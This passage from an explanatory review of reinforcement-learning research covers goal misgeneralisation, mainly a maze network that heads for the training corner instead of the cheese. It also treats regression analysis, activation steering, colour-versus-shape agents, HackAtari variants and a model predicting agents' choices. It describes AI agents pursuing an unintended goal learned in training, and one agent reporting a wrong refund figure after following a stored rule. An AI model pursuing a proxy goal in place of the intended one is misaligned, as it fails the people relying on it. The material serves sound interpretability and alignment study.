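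The results are also mostly success rates, which stay the same if a change helps as many tasks as it harms. The rules did sometimes change what an agent did. In one shopping task, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It followed a stored rule against opening an order's details when the total is already visible, and reported $2,126.32. Without the rules, it opened the order and found the correct figure, $365.42. Comparing actions step by step, with and without the rules, would detect such effects even when they cancel out in the success rate.

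Dependence on raw records is just as ambiguous. An agent that copies the recorded steps would do worse without the records, and so would one that works out a general strategy from them and applies it to the new task. Replacing the records with unrelated ones can mislead an agent as well as deprive it of help, so the drop from 78.4% to 47.8% doesn't measure how much the original records contributed.

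An analyst could separate copying from a general strategy by choosing new tasks in which the recorded steps fail but the strategy behind them works. The analyst could also test whether an agent follows written rules by storing a rule that the model cannot get from any other source, such as which of two identical drawers holds the keys in a series of houses. If the analyst then reverses the rule, an agent that follows it should open the other drawer first.

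## A maze-solving network that heads for the corner

We learn nothing from removing or altering an agent's history if the agent has none. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network that has no memory and sees its whole maze in every image. It still learned a shortcut, which was to head for the corner.

The network controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, and the mouse learned to reach it nearly every time. When the researchers put the cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes walked past the turning to the cheese and on towards the top-right corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates well but heads for the wrong place. The mazes have no loops,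 so a wall-follower that couldn't see the cheese would reach it in all of them, given enough steps.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this network in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. On a loop-free map, there is one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner, and the decision square is where they split. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and reaching the cheese doesn't show whether the mouse was heading for the cheese or the corner. In training, the decision square was almost always inside the 5×5 area, so heading for the corner was correct for most of the walk.

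The researchers ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that forced a choice between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in 69.1% of the mazes in an earlier sample. Neither seeking only the corner nor seeking only the cheese would explain these rates.

### Predicting success from the layout

Peli and Alex, who both worked on the paper, describe the statistics more fully in a forum post. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from features x₁, x₂ and so on:

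P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

A negative coefficient b means that success becomes less likely as the feature grows. Of the eleven features they tried, ten were distances between landmarks, measured either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line, and the other was based on the cheese's coordinates. Always predicting success is right 71.4% of the time, and only six features did better than that on their own.

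| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese to 5×5 area, straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 | |
| cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| cheese to 5×5 area, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | |
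| cheese to corner square, steps | 73.2% | 1.142 | |

With all six distances, the predictions were 84.1% accurate. Three of the distances kept a negative coefficient across 2,000 random splits of the data, and a regression on those three was 82.4% accurate. That regression made about 40% fewer errors than always predicting success.

### Why the coefficients are hard to read as causes

Each of the six distances has a negative coefficient when it is the only one in the regression. When all six are included, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of +1.142, as if the mouse preferred cheese far from the corner. The sign changes because the distances are strongly correlated.

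Suppose the mouse's success depends only on a distance a, with a coefficient of −2, and another distance b is almost equal to a. The sums −2a, −3a + b and −5a + 3b then give almost the same predictions, and chance variation in the sample determines which one the regression produces. The last two would suggest that a larger b helps the mouse, although b has no effect.

The variance inflation factor measures this problem. It is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. The factor is about 108 for the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5×5 area, so the other features predict 99% of the variation in each.

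Keeping only three distances reduces the problem but does not remove it. The two distances between the cheese and the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, and each has an inflation factor of nearly 5. Leaving out either one lowered the accuracy by less than a percentage point, while leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered it to 75.9%. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square did not change the accuracy.

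Peli and Alex therefore also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured its first move at the decision square, because a longer route also gives the mouse more chances to take a wrong turn. Edits to the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square were harder to make and gave mixed results.

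Langosco and colleagues had trained one network for each size of cheese area from 1×1 to 15×15, and Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the networks for the 13 largest sizes. The coefficients for the steps to the cheese and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the decision square was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The first two influences on the mouse's choice are therefore well supported, but the influence of straight-line distance is doubtful.

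### Several tendencies or one fixed goal

Peli and Alex think the network has several tendencies, which they call shards, whose strength depends on the situation. For instance, a tendency to go to cheese might be stronger when the cheese is nearby and close to the corner, as it was in training.

The simplest alternative is an agent that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounts later rewards. If the cheese is c steps away and the corner k steps away, it goes for the cheese when

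γᶜ × (value of cheese) > γᵏ × (value of corner),

where γ is the discount factor. Straight-line distances don't appear in this rule, so an effect of straight-line distance counts against it.

However, the regression doesn't settle the dispute, because the post describes a fixed goal that could account for both well-supported influences. The agent would receive some value on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, would discount later rewards, and wouldn't know that the cheese ends the game. Cheese far from the corner or many steps away would then be less attractive. Peli and Alex doubt that this model would predict the mouse's choices well, but they didn't test it. The model doesn't account for the influence of the straight-line distance between the cheese and the decision square, but the evidence for that influence is the weakest.

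More data from the decision square wouldn't settle the question either, because an agent whose priorities change as it walks can make the same choice there as one with a complicated fixed goal. To tell the two agents apart, an analyst has to compare each agent's choices at several places in the same maze.

### Would slightly different training remove the effect?

A commenter on the post argued that these statistics matter only for a network that often fails. The commenter predicted that slightly better training would produce a network that seeks only the cheese, and that putting the cheese in the bottom-right corner in some training mazes would be enough to raise success well above 69%.

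One of the researchers disagreed. A network with a quarter as many channels had also learned to reach the cheese every time in training, so the larger one was unlikely to be too weak for the task. Retrained networks behaved similarly, and even the network trained with a 15×15 cheese area sometimes missed the cheese. The researcher agreed that placing the cheese on 25 fixed squares spread throughout the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-finder, but neither of them reported trying it.

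The results for different cheese areas partly support each side. Langosco and colleagues found that success in the fully random mazes rose as the area grew, but that the network kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large. The networks trained with areas of 1×1 and 2×2 never went for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The reader guessed that the 15×15 network would succeed more than 95% of the time, and the researcher called this a "nice prediction". But many of the mazes are no bigger than 15×15, so the training area covers them entirely and they hardly test generalisation.

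In a different game, CoinRun, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run to the end and often missed coins placed elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so on average it falls at most α short of the best agent. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the corner-seeker.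 For example, the shortcut can survive if the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of mazes and ε is 0.03. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

One remedy is to keep training the agent on the mazes in which it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that heads for the corner then keeps getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In experiments with grid mazes, this worked better than ordinary training but sometimes failed. The designer must also be able to generate such mazes and reward the agent correctly in them.

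### Moving the cheese inside the network

The regression describes when the mouse goes for the cheese, but not what happens inside the network. Mini and colleagues looked at a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to the layout of the image. In 11 of the channels, the high activations appeared where the cheese was.

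To check whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels must therefore carry something besides the location of the cheese, since otherwise the second figure would be zero.

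The researchers then raised just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places further from the route to the top-right corner. The researchers measured its effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to a target square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. These averages are per move, so with a value of 0.7, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a mistake only about 3% of the time. Actually moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

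They also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activation. The difference between the activations with and without the cheese gave a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and the mouse usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did nothing.

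These edits confirm that the cheese's location influences the mouse, even though the mouse often goes elsewhere. They also support the regression's finding that cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less, because the mouse tended to ignore false cheese there too. They don't show whether the network has several tendencies or one fixed goal, since either kind of agent has to represent where the cheese is.

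A later analysis of the same network looked for the parts that make the mouse head for the corner instead of the cheese. It found channels in the last convolutional layer that seemed to represent directions. High activation in channel 121, for instance, meant "go up". When the cheese was in the training area and this channel was highly active, the path to the cheese almost always led up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

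Setting channel 121 to zero raised success from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This shows that the channel makes the mouse go up. It is weaker evidence that the channel makes the mouse seek the corner, because the mouse rarely needs to go up in these mazes, and weakening any upward tendency would help. Why the channel becomes active on the way to the corner remains unexplained.

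### A thousand networks and a yellow line

All these edits were made to one trained network. A network trained the same way but with a different random seed starts from different weights and may learn something else.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to reach a yellow line. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million episodes to find out why.

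The researchers first noticed that shrinking the game's image to the network's input size made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The network may therefore have chosen the gem partly because the line was often missing from its input. The researchers built a simpler 5×5 maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

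The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. On a black background, this is what it would see:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| yellow line or gem | visible | visible |
| red line | visible | invisible |
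| green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that uses only the green grid will choose a yellow gem over a red line because it can't see the red line. Training rewards the use of either grid equally, so the random seed can determine which one the agent uses. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red and a green line on a black background, roughly equal numbers preferred each. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The remaining variation must have other causes, and some agents may have learned the shape.

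They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained ten agents would have a 98% chance of missing behaviour that rare.

One trained network can prove that a training method can produce a behaviour, and editing the network can show how it does so, but neither shows what the method usually produces. The same caution applies to the anticlockwise order in Coin Collector, since Yuan and colleagues don't say how many training runs produced it.

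### Atari games made easier

An agent that fails in a changed environment may have relied on a shortcut, or the new environment may just be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the second explanation by making games easier. Their HackAtari collection contains more than 200 variations of Atari games, which they made by changing values in each game's memory as it runs.

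In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can use that paddle to judge where the ball is. In one variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This would hardly trouble a person, but agents that rely on the opponent's paddle do worse. Maps of which parts of the image influence the agent don't reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

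The researchers compared agents to about 130 people on one variation of each of 15 games. People improved in 13 games and got worse in two. IMPALA, which coped best among the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15. Some agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels lost less, but they also struggled when the rules changed.

The results show that many agents depend on details that a person can do without, but not how common this is, because the researchers picked variations in which most agents were already doing worse. The comparison also favours people, who could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version while the agents' networks stayed fixed. A lower score doesn't identify the shortcut. In Pong the researchers chose a specific cue and changed it, as Déletang and colleagues did with the floor in grass-sand.

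### Predicting choices from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict what an agent will do in new environments from what it was trained on. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others on two goals in sequence. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

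Their method, latent policy gradients, gives each object a value v that depends on its colour and shape. The predicted probability that the agent reaches object a before object b is

P(a) = eᵛᵃ / (eᵛᵃ + eᵛᵇ + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The values come from ten hidden numbers. The method simulates training by adjusting these numbers step by step in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach its training goal. Raising the value of a red cross also raises the values of similar objects, and a table of similarities, fitted once for all the agents, determines by how much.

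For example, if an agent trains only on a red cross and all values start at zero, the published similarities give the red cross a value of 1.43, a blue cross 0.90 and a red diamond 0.42 at the end of simulated training. Given a choice between the blue cross and the red diamond, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 49% of runs, the red diamond first in 31% and neither in 20%.

In this example, shape counts for more than colour, as it generally did for Brown and Young's agents. Langosco and colleagues' network had seemed to prefer colour. The two results come from different networks, objects and images, so neither supports a general rule about what agents prefer.

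The method predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near-ties, and in 79.0% when the comparison ignored runs that reached neither object. The researchers measured both figures on the agents they had used to fit the method, but its average prediction error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153 on agents it had not been fitted to. Treating all three outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368. When they fitted the method only to agents with one training goal and applied it to agents with two, the error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal chances.

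A version that considered only the most recent goal had an error of 0.204, so the earlier goal still affected what agents did. The order of the goals mattered much less, since a version that ignored it had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full method's.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. They argue that the large number of similar histories partly makes up for this, but they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ. The ten hidden numbers summarise behaviour, so they can predict which object an agent will choose even if they correspond to nothing in its network of 4.8 million weights.
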